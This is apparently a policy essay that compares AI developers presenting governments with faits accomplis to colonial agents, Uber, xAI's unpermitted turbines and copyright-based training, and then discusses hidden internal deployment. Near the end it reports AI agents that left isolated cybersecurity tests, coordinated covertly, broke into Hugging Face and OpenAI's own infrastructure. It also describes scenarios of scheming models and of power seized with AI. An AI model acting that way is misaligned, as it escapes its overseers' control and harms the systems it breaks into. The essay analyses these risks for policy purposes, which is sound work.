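Land grabs set one state against another, but an AI developer usually operates under the laws of the government it might surprise, and that government often wants it to prosper. A closer parallel is the colonial officer or trader who took territory without orders and left his own government to decide whether to keep it. In 1819, for instance, Sir Stamford Raffles acquired Singapore for the British Empire without London's authorisation.

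Nicholas Anderson's *Inadvertent Expansion*, a study of how great powers have gained territory since 1816, examines cases of this kind. He calls expansion inadvertent when people on the edge of a state or empire plan and carry it out without permission from the leaders in the capital. The leaders then accept or reject the result. Anderson therefore has to explain both why the agents acted and why the leaders responded as they did.

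### Why agents act and why capitals accept

Anderson treats the agent's decision as a principal-agent problem, which can arise only when one party (the principal) delegates decisions to another (the agent) who knows more and wants something different. Colonial agents often met both conditions. When the explorer Gennadii Nevelskoi annexed the Amur basin for Russia in 1850, a reply from St Petersburg took at least five months. In 1878 the British colonial secretary complained about an official in southern Africa, "I cannot really control him without a telegraph." The official's forces conquered the Zulu kingdom the following year.

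Agents and their governments wanted different things partly because they had different responsibilities. A governor on the frontier saw a local threat or opportunity and wanted to act quickly, while a minister had to consider the other great powers and politics at home. Some agents also wanted promotion, profit or glory.

The agents also often expected their government to back them. Economists call it moral hazard when people take bigger risks because someone else will bear the consequences. Leaders had too many remote posts to fill them all with more obedient agents. Punishing disobedient agents was hard when they succeeded, because the public tended to side with them, and distance made close supervision impossible.

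Once an agent had taken a territory, the government only had to decide whether to keep it. In a made-up example, a territory is worth 60 to a government and would cost 40 to acquire and 30 to govern. The government wouldn't order the conquest, because the total cost of 70 is more than the territory is worth. But if an agent has already spent the 40, keeping the territory costs only 30 more, so the government accepts it.

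Domestic politics and national prestige also encouraged governments to accept what their agents had done. Politicians and newspapers rallied to their compatriots, and giving up a territory looked humiliating, whereas never taking it would not have. Tsar Nicholas I said of the Amur annexation, "Where once the Russian flag has been raised, never shall it be lowered." Leaders also had an incentive to accept a seizure quickly and hide their loss of control.

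Agents deliberately added to these pressures. For his 1890 expedition into what became Rhodesia, the businessman Cecil Rhodes recruited young men from influential families so that the government in London would find it harder to abandon them.

Geopolitical risk was the main factor that discouraged leaders from accepting territory their agents had seized. The danger could be economic isolation, war with a regional power or a clash with another great power. Governments have often run such risks for conquests they planned themselves, but Anderson argues that they are more reluctant when someone else has chosen the time and place and they have had no chance to prepare.

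Home governments sometimes refused for other reasons. In 1835 the British colonial secretary gave up land in the Transkei, in southern Africa, because he thought it worthless and because the treatment of its inhabitants had revolted the British public.

### What the figures measure

Anderson collected 258 cases of great-power expansion between 1816 and 2014 and could establish who had ordered 251 of them. Agents had acted without authorisation in 55 of those, or 22 percent. An earlier article, Anderson (2022), *Push and Pull on the Periphery*, put the share at "nearly 25 percent". The true share may be higher, because leaders sometimes suppressed or destroyed the records of these episodes.

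He then compared cases by whether the territory had a telegraph station and by whether taking it was risky. He counted an expansion as risky if, for example, the territory belonged to another great power, bordered one or was allied with one.

| Condition | Share unauthorised where present | Share unauthorised where absent | Difference after controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telegraph station in the territory | 8% | 38% | 23 percentage points |
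| High geopolitical risk | 9% | 32% | 14 percentage points |

The controls included the year, the distance from the capital, whether a wider war was under way, and the expanding state's power and type of government. Another control, how well the state could gather information about its own population and territory, had no clear effect. A communication line to the place itself seems to have mattered more than a capable bureaucracy at home.

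The telegraph finding has two possible explanations. Ministers may have used the telegraph to stop some seizures and to permit others, which would then count as authorised. The finding on risk is less robust, because it loses statistical significance once Anderson controls for expansion in sub-Saharan Africa, where 24 of the 55 unauthorised cases took place.

A more serious limit is that the data contain only successful expansions. Capitals accepted 55 out of 60 claims, or 92 percent, if they refused five others, but only half if they refused another 55. Nobody knows how many they refused, because a claim that a government quickly disowned often left little trace. The 9 percent figure for risky territory doesn't measure refusals either, since capitals may have turned such claims down or agents may have expected a refusal and stayed away. To find out what influenced leaders' decisions, Anderson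 relies on pairs of case studies, each with one accepted claim and one refused.

Anderson has found no documented case since Japan's invasion of Manchuria in 1931 in which a great power gained territory through agents acting without orders. But data from Altman and Lee, which cover all states, suggest that armed forces may have acted without civilian orders in about one in five conquest attempts since 1950. The war in eastern Ukraine may also have started without orders. In April 2014 Igor Girkin, a former Russian intelligence officer, crossed the border with 52 volunteers and helped set off the fighting. Some historians and journalists believe he was defying the Russian government, which later felt bound to support the uprising. If they are right, Girkin presented a fait accompli to Russia's leaders as well as Ukraine's.

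### One agent, accepted and then refused

The German nationalist Carl Peters claimed territory in East Africa twice without his government's permission. German leaders accepted his claims in 1885 and refused them in 1890, so *Inadvertent Expansion* uses the two episodes as one of its paired comparisons.

In 1884 Peters co-founded the Society for German Colonisation, a private body that had raised money from about 350 members. The Foreign Office had rejected several of his schemes, and the society's leaders feared a shareholder revolt. That September he wrote to the Foreign Office announcing that he was going to East Africa, without asking permission, and left before anyone could reply. A reply approved by Chancellor Otto von Bismarck was waiting for him in Zanzibar, warning that the government would not protect any territory he claimed. Peters later wrote that he had chosen to "accept the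 risk of retrospective rejection".

In a little over a month, he and his companions signed at least ten treaties with local chiefs, after handing out rum and gifts, and claimed some 140,000 square kilometres. Bismarck received a detailed report on 15 February 1885 and decided to accept the claims nine days later. According to *Bismarck and the German Interest in East Africa, 1884–1885* (2009), he also approved further expeditions.

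Bismarck had little enthusiasm for colonies, but he had more to lose by refusing this one than by accepting it. The society had offered to run the territory itself, at minimal expense to the state. His allies in parliament had just gained ground in an election after campaigning on colonial policy. Britain needed German diplomatic support in Egypt and had told him that its interests lay mainly in the island of Zanzibar, not the mainland.

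The society's forecast of the cost was badly wrong. The company that Peters ran in East Africa was close to bankruptcy when the government bailed it out in 1887, and a revolt the next year led Bismarck to ask parliament to fund a military operation. Bismarck had to judge the colony's future cost largely from the claims of people who wanted him to keep it. An agent's superior knowledge can therefore make the original move possible and also distort the government's decision about it.

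Peters set out again in 1889. His public purpose was to rescue Emin Pasha, a German-born administrator cut off in southern Sudan, but he also meant to claim Uganda and the upper Nile. This time Bismarck tried to stop him by planting hostile stories in newspapers and lobbying the expedition's backers, and a joint German and British naval blockade led to the seizure of its weapons. Peters slipped past the blockade with just over 100 people, instead of the more than 700 he had planned for, and signed eight to ten treaties in which local rulers accepted German protection.

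Britain now cared far more about the territory, because it had decided to stay in Egypt and regarded the whole Nile valley as essential to holding Egypt. Germany was at odds with France and Russia and needed British friendship. In May 1890 the German foreign minister assured British officials that his government would treat anything Peters did as void. Under a treaty signed on 1 July, Germany gave up its claims in Kenya and Uganda and received, among other things, the small North Sea archipelago of Heligoland. Peters learned of the treaty when he reached the coast two weeks later.

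The change of leadership makes the comparison more persuasive. Kaiser Wilhelm II, who had dismissed Bismarck in March 1890, was much keener on empire, yet his government refused the territory. But other things had changed besides British opposition. Germany had already recognised much of the area as part of Britain's sphere of influence, and the revolt had shown how expensive Peters's colonies could be. The two episodes are consistent with Anderson's emphasis on geopolitical risk, but they don't isolate its effect.

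The refusal also did little to discourage the next agent. German leaders worried about Peters's popularity, so the Kaiser decorated him, and within about a year he was back in East Africa as an imperial commissioner.

### Rhodes and the limits of a charter

Peters first sailed without official permission, but Rhodes's British South Africa Company had a royal charter when it moved into what became Rhodesia in 1890. In his foreword to Paci's *Sovereign Corporations* (2026), the historian Teodoro Tagliaferri places Rhodes's company in a late revival of the company-state, a trading company to which a government delegates powers such as making treaties, collecting taxes and using armed force. In its first report, the company described itself as administering 500,000 square miles "under the British Flag".

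The charter rested on agreements with local rulers that covered minerals but not land. Lobengula, king of the Ndebele, thought he had granted only the right to mine. Anderson classes the acquisition as unauthorised despite the charter, so a company with a valid licence can still present its government with a fait accompli by exceeding the licence's terms.

British ministers had expected the charter to save public money and give them more control over Rhodes than they would have had over an ordinary company, but the supervision was weak. Of the three directors who were supposed to represent the public interest, two paid little attention to the company and the third fell under Rhodes's influence. The company also covered the costs of the British official posted to Lobengula's court, although a senior civil servant had warned that this could compromise the official's independence.

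### How far AI developers resemble colonial agents

The monitoring problem applies well to AI developers. A developer knows more than any official about what its models can do and how its staff use them. It also watches its competitors every day, as a frontier governor watched his neighbours, while ministers have many other concerns.

Disclosure rules could do for regulators some of what the telegraph did for colonial ministers. But Anderson explains that the telegraph still left agents with a good deal of freedom, because cables reached the coasts long before the interior, and agents still wrote the reports and could ignore the replies. Officials may learn little about internal use from a law that requires a report on each public release, and the developer usually writes that report. Even California's quarterly summaries of risk from internal use may contain news that is three months old.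 That is older than news from Burma was when it reached London in 1852, when a message and its reply took about four months, or roughly two each way.

Information is also of limited use to a government that cannot enforce its decisions. Manchuria had a telegraph connection in 1931, but the Japanese army there was largely independent of the civilian government. Its invasion brought down one prime minister, and an assassin later killed his successor. The Italian government had a similar problem in 1919, when the poet Gabriele D'Annunzio seized the port of Fiume with the help of soldiers disobeying direct orders. AI companies don't command armies, and courts can compel them to obey. But a regulator that learns of a dangerous deployment cannot halt it without the legal power to do so.

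The pressures on a government to accept a fait accompli also have close counterparts in AI. Developers use private money to train models, just as Peters's society paid for his first expedition, so a government may see a finished system as a benefit that cost it nothing. Customers and investors would object to losing the system, and politicians might treat it as a source of national prestige. A developer that expects this support has less reason to ask for approval first.

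Chartered companies, however, exercised powers that a state had delegated to them, whereas most AI developers are private firms that need no delegated authority to build a product. Anderson notes that private citizens who act entirely without government support, as Peters did in East Africa, usurp the state's authority more than they abuse a delegated task. A developer that lawfully releases a model does neither. The principal-agent account fits better when a government has given a developer a contract or a conditional licence and the developer exceeds its terms.

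The two cases also differ in what happens if the government does nothing. Peters needed Bismarck's approval, because without German protection his treaties would have been worth little against a rival power. If Bismarck had ignored him, the claims would probably have failed. A developer can sell a model without government approval, so the model stays in use if the government does nothing. Other companies have relied on the same inaction when they built first and settled the law later. This puts a regulator in a weaker position than Bismarck, even though it has far better means of communication.

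German leaders refused Uganda because keeping it would have antagonised Britain. With AI, foreign rivalry may have the opposite effect, because a government may fear that ordering the withdrawal of a powerful system would help a foreign competitor. If so, the factor that most often led capitals to refuse territory would lead governments to accept the system, and Anderson's theory would predict few reversals.

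Foreign pressure can push a government either to accept or to reject a fait accompli. In the colonial period, rivalry sometimes favoured acceptance, and agents regularly warned their governments that the other great powers were watching. A government might reject an AI deployment, however, if a foreign state threatened sanctions over it or if it breached an international agreement. Much depends on whether other governments demand that the system be withdrawn or try to build their own.

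AI also differs in who bears the harm. Africans suffered most from Peters's expeditions, but they had no vote in Germany, so their suffering put little pressure on German leaders. A dangerous AI system could injure the deploying government's own citizens. Public opinion might then favour withdrawing the system, as it favoured withdrawal from the Transkei in 1835, if people learned of the danger while withdrawal was still possible.

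## Companies that built first and settled the law later

*Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Pollman and Barry, 2017) uses its title term for businesses whose plans depend to a significant degree on changing the law. These businesses can seek the change through ordinary politics, as Tesla did when it fought state laws that prevented it from selling cars directly to drivers.

One tactic Pollman and Barry describe closely resembles a fait accompli. A company enters a market quickly, often where the law is unclear, and tries to become "too big to ban" before regulators can respond. If regulators do respond, the company asks its users to defend it. In terms of the earlier model, growth makes reversal more disruptive, and users make sure politicians notice the disruption. Pollman and Barry think the approach suits well-funded, well-connected companies that can expand quickly, especially when they challenge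 state and local laws.

### Uber

Uber started offering rides in San Francisco in 2010 as UberCab. That October, city and state regulators ordered it to stop because it had no licence to run a transport business. The company dropped "Cab" from its name and carried on. It had a reasonable argument at this stage, because its drivers were licensed chauffeurs and it could say it only connected them with passengers.

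The argument weakened when ordinary people began driving passengers in their own cars, a service that two companies smaller than Uber, Lyft and Sidecar, introduced in California in 2012. Uber held back at first because the drivers risked fines, but regulators in most cities did not act against its competitors. In April 2013, Uber announced that it would treat such inaction as tacit approval and offer the service too.

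California legalised ride-hailing in September 2013 by creating a new category of transport company, with rules on insurance, driver background checks and vehicle inspections. Within about four years, more than forty states had passed their own laws.

Uber was more confrontational in Portland, Oregon, where it launched without permission in December 2014 and the city sued. The company suspended its service while officials wrote new rules, then returned the following spring. The *New York Times* later revealed that Uber had used a tool called Greyball to show suspected enforcement officers a fake version of its app, so they couldn't book a ride and catch the driver. Unclear law doesn't explain this evasion, even if it may excuse the launch.

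Pollman and Barry also describe how Uber rallied its riders and drivers to pressure politicians. In 2015, New York Mayor Bill de Blasio proposed limiting the growth of app-based car services. Uber added a feature to its app showing the long waits it predicted under his plan, and invited riders to complain to the city. The city dropped the proposal, but three years later it stopped issuing most new licences for such cars and set minimum pay for their drivers. New York had always required Uber's cars and drivers to hold city licences, so it could limit the company's growth without banning anything its customers already used.

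Other governments refused to accept the unlicensed service. A Frankfurt court banned it throughout Germany in March 2015. French police detained two Uber executives that June, and the company suspended the service there within days. Danish prosecutors charged drivers, and Uber left Denmark in 2017 after parliament passed a law requiring taximeters. Later that year, the European Union's highest court ruled that Uber provided a transport service, which left national governments free to require licences.

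These governments had several advantages. Their laws already required a licence to carry passengers for money, so they could act without passing a new one. They could also punish Uber's drivers, who lived locally and had much less to gain from a long legal fight than the company did. Organised taxi drivers pressed the governments to act. Enforcement could still leave customers with Uber, because the company could switch to licensed drivers, as it did in France and Germany. Uber returned to Denmark in 2025 by working with a licensed taxi company.

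A state could also override a city's rules after Uber had failed to defeat them locally. In May 2016, voters in Austin, Texas, kept a rule requiring fingerprint checks for drivers, although Uber and Lyft had spent more than $8 million campaigning against it. Both companies left the city. A year later, the state legislature replaced Austin's rules with weaker ones, and both companies returned.

Uber became legal in most of the United States and was worth about $80 billion when it went public in 2019. Its early penalties were tiny by comparison, such as a $20,000 fine from California in 2012. The main reversal was in parts of Europe, where governments ended its unlicensed service.

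The public gained too. A team of economists that included Steven Levitt and an Uber employee estimated that the company's cheapest service was worth $6.8 billion more to American riders in 2015 than they paid for it. That figure doesn't include losses to others, such as owners of New York taxi licences, which had sold for about $1 million each before app-based services helped to destroy most of their value. But it supports Uber's claim that the old rules kept out something people wanted.

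### xAI's gas turbines

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, needed electricity for its data centres around Memphis, Tennessee, faster than it could get it from permanent plants. It brought in gas turbines mounted on trailers. The federal Clean Air Act requires a company to obtain a permit before it builds a major source of air pollution, and the permit obliges it to use the best available pollution controls.

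The first site was in Memphis. According to the *Complaint* (2026) that the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, filed in a later lawsuit, 16 turbines were powering the Colossus 1 data centre by August 2024. An xAI subsidiary had not applied for an air permit. The NAACP believes there were 35 turbines by the end of March 2025. The county health department initially held that temporary turbines could run for up to a year without a permit. In July 2025, almost a year after the first turbines were in use, it issued a permit for 15 permanent ones. The permit limits their emissions of nitrogen oxides, a main cause of smog, to 87 tons a year.

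xAI then did much the same across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, to power its Colossus 2 data centre. The NAACP alleges that an xAI executive had told a public meeting that the company would be "copying and pasting" what it had done in Memphis.

This time xAI contacted the regulator first. On 25 July 2025 it told Mississippi's environmental department that it planned to install turbines and believed it needed no permits. Four days later the department agreed, provided that each turbine stayed on its trailer and left within twelve months. The table shows what happened next. The 2025 figures come from the NAACP, the June 2026 figure from court filings cited in Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026), and the July figure from the Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order*.

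| Date | Temporary turbines in Southaven |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2025 | 3 |
| 31 October 2025 | 18 |
| December 2025 | 27 |
| June 2026 | 57 |
| July 2026 | 69 |

In January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ruled that turbines like these need permits before they can run. Drone footage showed them still running nearly two weeks later, according to *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, a page by the NAACP's lawyers at Earthjustice.

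In March, Mississippi issued a permit for a separate, permanent plant on the same site. Wittenberg (2026) reported in *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines* that an xAI official had discussed the project at the White House a week earlier. The permit covers 41 turbines with a total capacity of 1,200 megawatts, but not the temporary turbines, and allows emissions of about 423 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. The NAACP estimates that the first 27 temporary turbines, with 495 megawatts of capacity, could emit about 1,700 tons, nearly ten times as much per megawatt. The difference is a rough measure of the pollution control that xAI avoided by not getting a permit first.

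In April 2026 the NAACP sued under a part of the Clean Air Act that lets private citizens enforce it, asking the court to stop the turbines until xAI had permits for them and to impose penalties. In June the U.S. Department of Justice, in *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), asked the court to end the case, arguing that only the executive branch may decide whether to enforce federal law. It added that the military relied on Grok, xAI's chatbot, and that cutting off its power would threaten national security. Mississippi warned of serious damage to its economy. In July the head of the EPA also backed the request, according to Kanu and Wittenberg (2026), in *EPA joins DOJ’s legal defense of Musk’s xAI*, although his agency had ruled six months earlier that such turbines needed permits.

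xAI similarly argued that others depended on the site. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026) summarises a brief that xAI filed in October. The company predicted that Grok would effectively stop working if the court shut down the turbines. It said that the site also supported models from Anthropic and Google, and that a shutdown would cost billions of dollars. It denied that the turbines had caused any breach of air-quality standards. Fourteen months after the first turbines arrived, xAI could cite the military, two state and federal administrations and its own competitors as reasons to keep them running.

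On 19 October, Judge Debra Brown let the Justice Department join the lawsuit but refused to let it dismiss the claims, as The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026) explains. The department then filed its own claim against the NAACP, seeking a declaration that it has the power to dismiss the claims, according to Moltzen (2026) in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*.

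On 30 October, Brown also rejected xAI's request to dismiss the lawsuit. She found that the turbines are not exempt as "mobile sources" (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). She accepted that Mississippi's regulator had told xAI otherwise, but held that the regulator's opinion did not bind the court. She had not yet decided whether xAI must pay penalties or stop the turbines.

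The state had originally excused the first turbines for twelve months, which had already passed by the time of that ruling, and it had extended some of the deadlines. Under a schedule announced in July, xAI agreed to start retiring the turbines on 18 August, but Rozier (2026), in *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines*, notes that some may stay up to five months longer than first allowed. xAI said in October that it had removed nearly a dozen, and it has promised to remove the rest by July 2027. It expects to have the permanent plant by then, so the site will have more generating capacity than before.

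xAI gained more than a year of electricity that it could not have had by waiting for the permanent plant. What it will pay is still unknown. The maximum penalty is $124,426 a day for each violation. For a single violation lasting from 1 August 2025 to 30 October 2026, that comes to about $57 million. The total could be several times higher if the court finds several violations, but even then it would be small beside the billions that xAI says a shutdown would cost. An order to stop the turbines is therefore a much stronger threat than the fine, provided that the court issues it while xAI still needs them.

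In Southaven, xAI had a legal argument when it acted, since a state regulator had confirmed its view in writing before the first turbine arrived. But the argument was weak under federal law, because the EPA's definition of a stationary turbine already included one mounted on a vehicle, as long as it didn't propel itself while working. xAI could have asked the EPA as well, or waited for a permit.

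Southaven is also an imperfect example of a fait accompli, because Mississippi consented and the federal government later supported the company. Local residents, however, had no say. The permit process would have let them comment before construction began, but instead they had to go to court afterwards, against both the company and their own governments.

### Training on copyrighted books

AI developers also copied millions of books without the consent of authors and publishers, before any court had ruled on whether they could use the books for training. Judges then had to decide whether the companies had needed that consent. American law allows some copying without permission as "fair use", depending on factors such as the purpose of the copy and its effect on the market for the original.

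The most detailed record comes from *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case that three authors brought in California in 2024. In early 2021 one of Anthropic's founders downloaded Books3, a collection of almost 200,000 pirated books. The company later took at least five million copies from Library Genesis and two million from the Pirate Library Mirror, both of which distribute books illegally. It then switched to buying printed books, cutting off their bindings and scanning the pages.

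In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training of a language model on books was fair use because the model turned them into something very different. He held that scanning purchased books was also fair use, but that downloading pirated books to build a permanent library was not. Alsup noted that Anthropic could have bought books, and quoted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, on wanting to avoid a "legal/practice/business slog".

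Two days later, another judge in the same court, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta in a similar case over training, but his reasoning was much less favourable to developers. He thought that training on books without permission would often be illegal, because a model can flood the market with competing works, but the writers who sued Meta had offered too little evidence of this. That February, a judge in Delaware had rejected a fair use defence in a case about a legal search tool built from a competitor's material. None of these decisions binds other courts, so it remained unsettled whether training on copyrighted work without permission is fair use.

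Anthropic still faced a trial over the pirated copies. Alsup had allowed the authors to sue on behalf of everyone whose work was affected, and American law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement. With about 480,000 eligible works, the theoretical maximum was over $70 billion. In September 2025 the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work, and to destroy the pirated files. Neither the settlement nor the ruling for Meta required a company to withdraw or retrain a model, although American authorities have ordered companies to delete models in other cases.

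The $1.5 billion settlement was large compared with the cost of buying the books, but small compared with Anthropic's value. Buying seven million books at an assumed $20 each would have cost $140 million, less than a tenth of the settlement, though scanning them would have added to the bill. Investors had valued Anthropic at $183 billion that same week, so the settlement came to less than 1 percent of the company's value. If the pirated books gave Anthropic even a modest lead at a critical time, it may have come out ahead, but no public evidence shows how much they contributed.

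Anthropic also had a far stronger legal argument for training than for downloading from pirate sites. Its argument for training was serious because a federal appeals court had decided in 2015 that Google could scan millions of books to make them searchable. The court in Anthropic's case rejected its argument for the downloads. A developer may therefore have good reason to treat one legal question as unsettled and still break a clear rule in the process of testing it.

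Authors have continued to sue. In December 2025 the journalist John Carreyrou and five other writers brought claims against Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Perplexity, arguing that group settlements let developers dispose of valuable claims too cheaply. Courts in Europe have disagreed about whether a model can contain an illegal copy. In November 2025 a Munich court decided that OpenAI's models had stored song lyrics and so infringed copyright, a week after a London judge found that an image model's weights were not an infringing copy. The Munich approach would put developers at greater risk of having to change or withdraw a model, because the problem would be in the model and not just in its training files.

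### How far later approval justifies acting first

The best defence of building first is that lawmakers rarely write rules for a service that doesn't exist. When California's commission legalised Uber's service, it could study real rides, accidents and insurance claims. A company that waited for a new law might have waited for years while taxi owners lobbied to keep out a competitor. Alsup's ruling on training also offers some support for building first, because he found that Anthropic, which had not sought permission, did not need it.

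Later approval is weaker evidence that a product is beneficial when people already depend on it. A legislature may pass the same law because the service is beneficial or because banning it would anger too many voters. One useful check is whether lawmakers could still impose conditions. California required insurance and inspections, and New York later limited the number of cars, so lawmakers could still make some important decisions after the first launches. In xAI's case, Mississippi set conditions at the start and then relaxed the deadline.

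The defence also depends on being able to correct mistakes. New York could wait three years to regulate Uber more strictly, although traffic and drivers' incomes suffered somewhat in the meantime. A regulator would not have that option with an AI model whose weights were already public.

These cases also give too favourable an impression of the strategy, because companies that succeeded are easier to remember. Napster, a music-sharing service launched in 1999, attracted tens of millions of users before any court had ruled on it. It too argued that its users were copying lawfully. Record companies sued within months, and in 2001 the courts ordered it to block copyrighted songs. Napster shut down its network that July and filed for bankruptcy the next year. Its popularity gave it little protection, because judges didn't depend on its users' votes and it had no licensed service ready to replace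 the original.

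## What developers can keep from view

Regulators could see Uber's cars on the street, and a drone could film xAI's turbines, but outsiders see nothing comparable when a company starts using a new AI model internally. In the earlier illustration, the regulator's chance of reversing a deployment depended on how soon officials detected it, so a developer that can keep a system private for months has an advantage that Uber lacked.

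### From training to release

After the main training run, a developer usually tests the model and trains it further to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests before releasing it. Staff may start using the model during this period, before it has the safeguards that customers will get. Selected partners may get access next, and then the public, though some models are never released publicly.

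| Stage | What outsiders can observe | What they usually can't |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | Data centres, chip purchases, demand for electricity | Which model the chips are training, and how much computing power has gone into it |
| Further training and testing | Results that the developer publishes or shares with testers | Dangerous abilities that the tests reveal |
| Internal deployment | Whatever the company or its staff report | Who uses the model, for what, and with which permissions |
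| Limited release | The announcement, and partners' accounts | What the model can do outside the agreed uses |
| Public release | The model's behaviour and the developer's own report on it | Whether a stronger model is already at work inside |

Even the training run is hard to interpret from outside. Scher and Thiergart (2024) explain in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors could count the chips in a data centre, but power consumption and similar signs probably wouldn't show what the chips were doing if the operator wanted to hide it. A developer could also spread a training run over several sites. Scher and Thiergart are mainly concerned with concealment by states, which have more resources for it than companies do.

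OpenAI unintentionally provided an example in August 2026, when it restricted work on its Astra model after finding early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. According to the September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the computing power used for one kind of training for Astra-class models fell by 59 percent in a week. Other models took up about 85 percent of the freed computing power. Anyone monitoring the data centres' electricity use would probably have noticed very little change.

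People may be a better source of information than chips, because an employee can know both that a model is running and what it is for. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to help verify a wide range of claims.

Stix and colleagues give several reasons why internal deployment could be riskier than a public release. Researchers sometimes use "helpful-only" models, which comply with harmful requests that the public version would refuse. A model that does research may also need access to the company's code and computing power, and perhaps to the systems that train and monitor its successors. The developer has less commercial reason to make a model safe when no customer will use it. Much of this was speculation when they wrote in 2025, because companies had published little about their internal practices.

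Two dangers could develop inside an AI developer without outsiders noticing. In the first, humans lose control of an AI system. A developer gives research work to a model without realising that it is scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals the developer didn't intend. The model helps to build its successors and gains access to more resources, while human reviewers struggle to keep up with the volume of its work. In the second, a small group with sole access to a very capable system uses it to accumulate power, and by the time anyone outside notices, democratic institutions may be unable to respond. Only the second scenario is a fait accompli that people chose, but in either case a government would find out too late.

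Something like a mild version of the first has already happened. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) recount how about 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated on an improvised message board when they were supposed to be completing cybersecurity tests in isolation. They got onto the internet without authorisation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face could have reported that break-in itself, but agents also compromised OpenAI's own research infrastructure, which outsiders could learn about only from OpenAI or its staff.

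Developers have sometimes kept models private for months or longer. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in 2023, and Stix and colleagues note that it finished Voice Engine, a speech model, more than a year before making it public. These delays don't by themselves suggest concealment. OpenAI spent much of the GPT-4 period on safety work, and Stix and colleagues commend its caution with Voice Engine. A rule requiring longer testing before release could lengthen the period of private use, unless the rule also covered internal deployment.

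### How the gap could widen

AI models now do part of the research that produces better AI models. Chan and colleagues describe a feedback loop that could result, in which better models do more of the research, faster, and so produce still better models. The loop could run quickly because a developer can use improved software in its research immediately, whereas new chips take years to manufacture. Once models match human experts at this research, a single leading developer would have enough computing power to run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, assuming running costs similar to today's.

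Whether progress would accelerate depends on the returns to research effort, or r. Each improvement enlarges the automated workforce, but the next improvement is usually harder to find. If r is below 1, the growing difficulty outweighs the larger workforce and progress slows. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at the same rate, and if r is above 1, it accelerates. Historical data from three areas of AI research give central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range after full automation, and nothing else held the research back, progress would be ten times faster than today within about a year and a half.

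The automation of AI research could be held back by the need for computing power to run experiments and data for training, by tasks that may resist automation, and by large training runs, which can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing power mixed and say they lack direct evidence on slow processes such as training runs. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft helped write their paper, so it draws on inside knowledge, but some of them work for companies trying to automate this research.

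Faster research would widen the gap between private and public capability even if companies released their models as promptly as before. Suppose a developer always releases a model six months after it starts using it internally. If the developer's research became ten times faster, those six months would contain five years of progress at today's pace. A government that judged the state of AI by released models would then be badly out of date.

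The companies' own figures suggest that automation is advancing quickly. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Anthropic instead measures the share of research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from 1 percent to 26 percent between March and August.

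OpenAI's agents are much better at some tasks than others. They failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). OpenAI's researchers still use them heavily. The median researcher's daily AI use, at list prices, was more than $600 in mid-August and $2,400 in October.

None of these figures measures how much faster research has become. OpenAI warned in September that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with its measures of activity, because the tasks that agents can't do become the bottleneck. People were still setting the priorities, and in the preceding six months they had intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. The figures show that the first part of the loop exists, but not that it has started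 to accelerate progress by itself.

### Secrecy, silence and deception

A company may keep information private to protect its business, to avoid drawing attention to a risk, or to deceive someone. The evidence for these motives varies widely.

Ordinary trade secrecy is common, and companies often admit to it. In its technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI declined to state the model's size or the computing power behind it, citing competition and safety. In its September 2026 publication, it promised to remain transparent about its research progress while protecting "security and proprietary information". Such secrecy is legitimate, but it can hide facts that a regulator needs. For instance, some developers treat the computing power behind their models as a trade secret, but California and New York use that quantity to decide which models their laws cover.

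There is also good evidence that developers withhold information about risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers some of the company's unreleased models but leaves out parts of a fuller internal version. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, assessed the internal version's section on misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

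After reading examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, the reviewers thought the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This didn't change their overall conclusion, which they based mainly on the models' limited abilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards. But limited abilities will provide less reassurance as models improve. If the safety of a future model depends on monitoring, withheld examples could decide whether the risk is acceptable, and a government that had read only the public evidence would have too favourable a view.

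Anthropic could have vetoed this review or redacted parts of it. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the publication process. Still, such a veto makes outside reviews harder to interpret, because the public might never hear of a review that a company blocked.

METR got much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which it published in November. Anthropic supplied extensive private data, and METR had the right to say whether any redactions mattered to its findings. METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but it thought Anthropic's July models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

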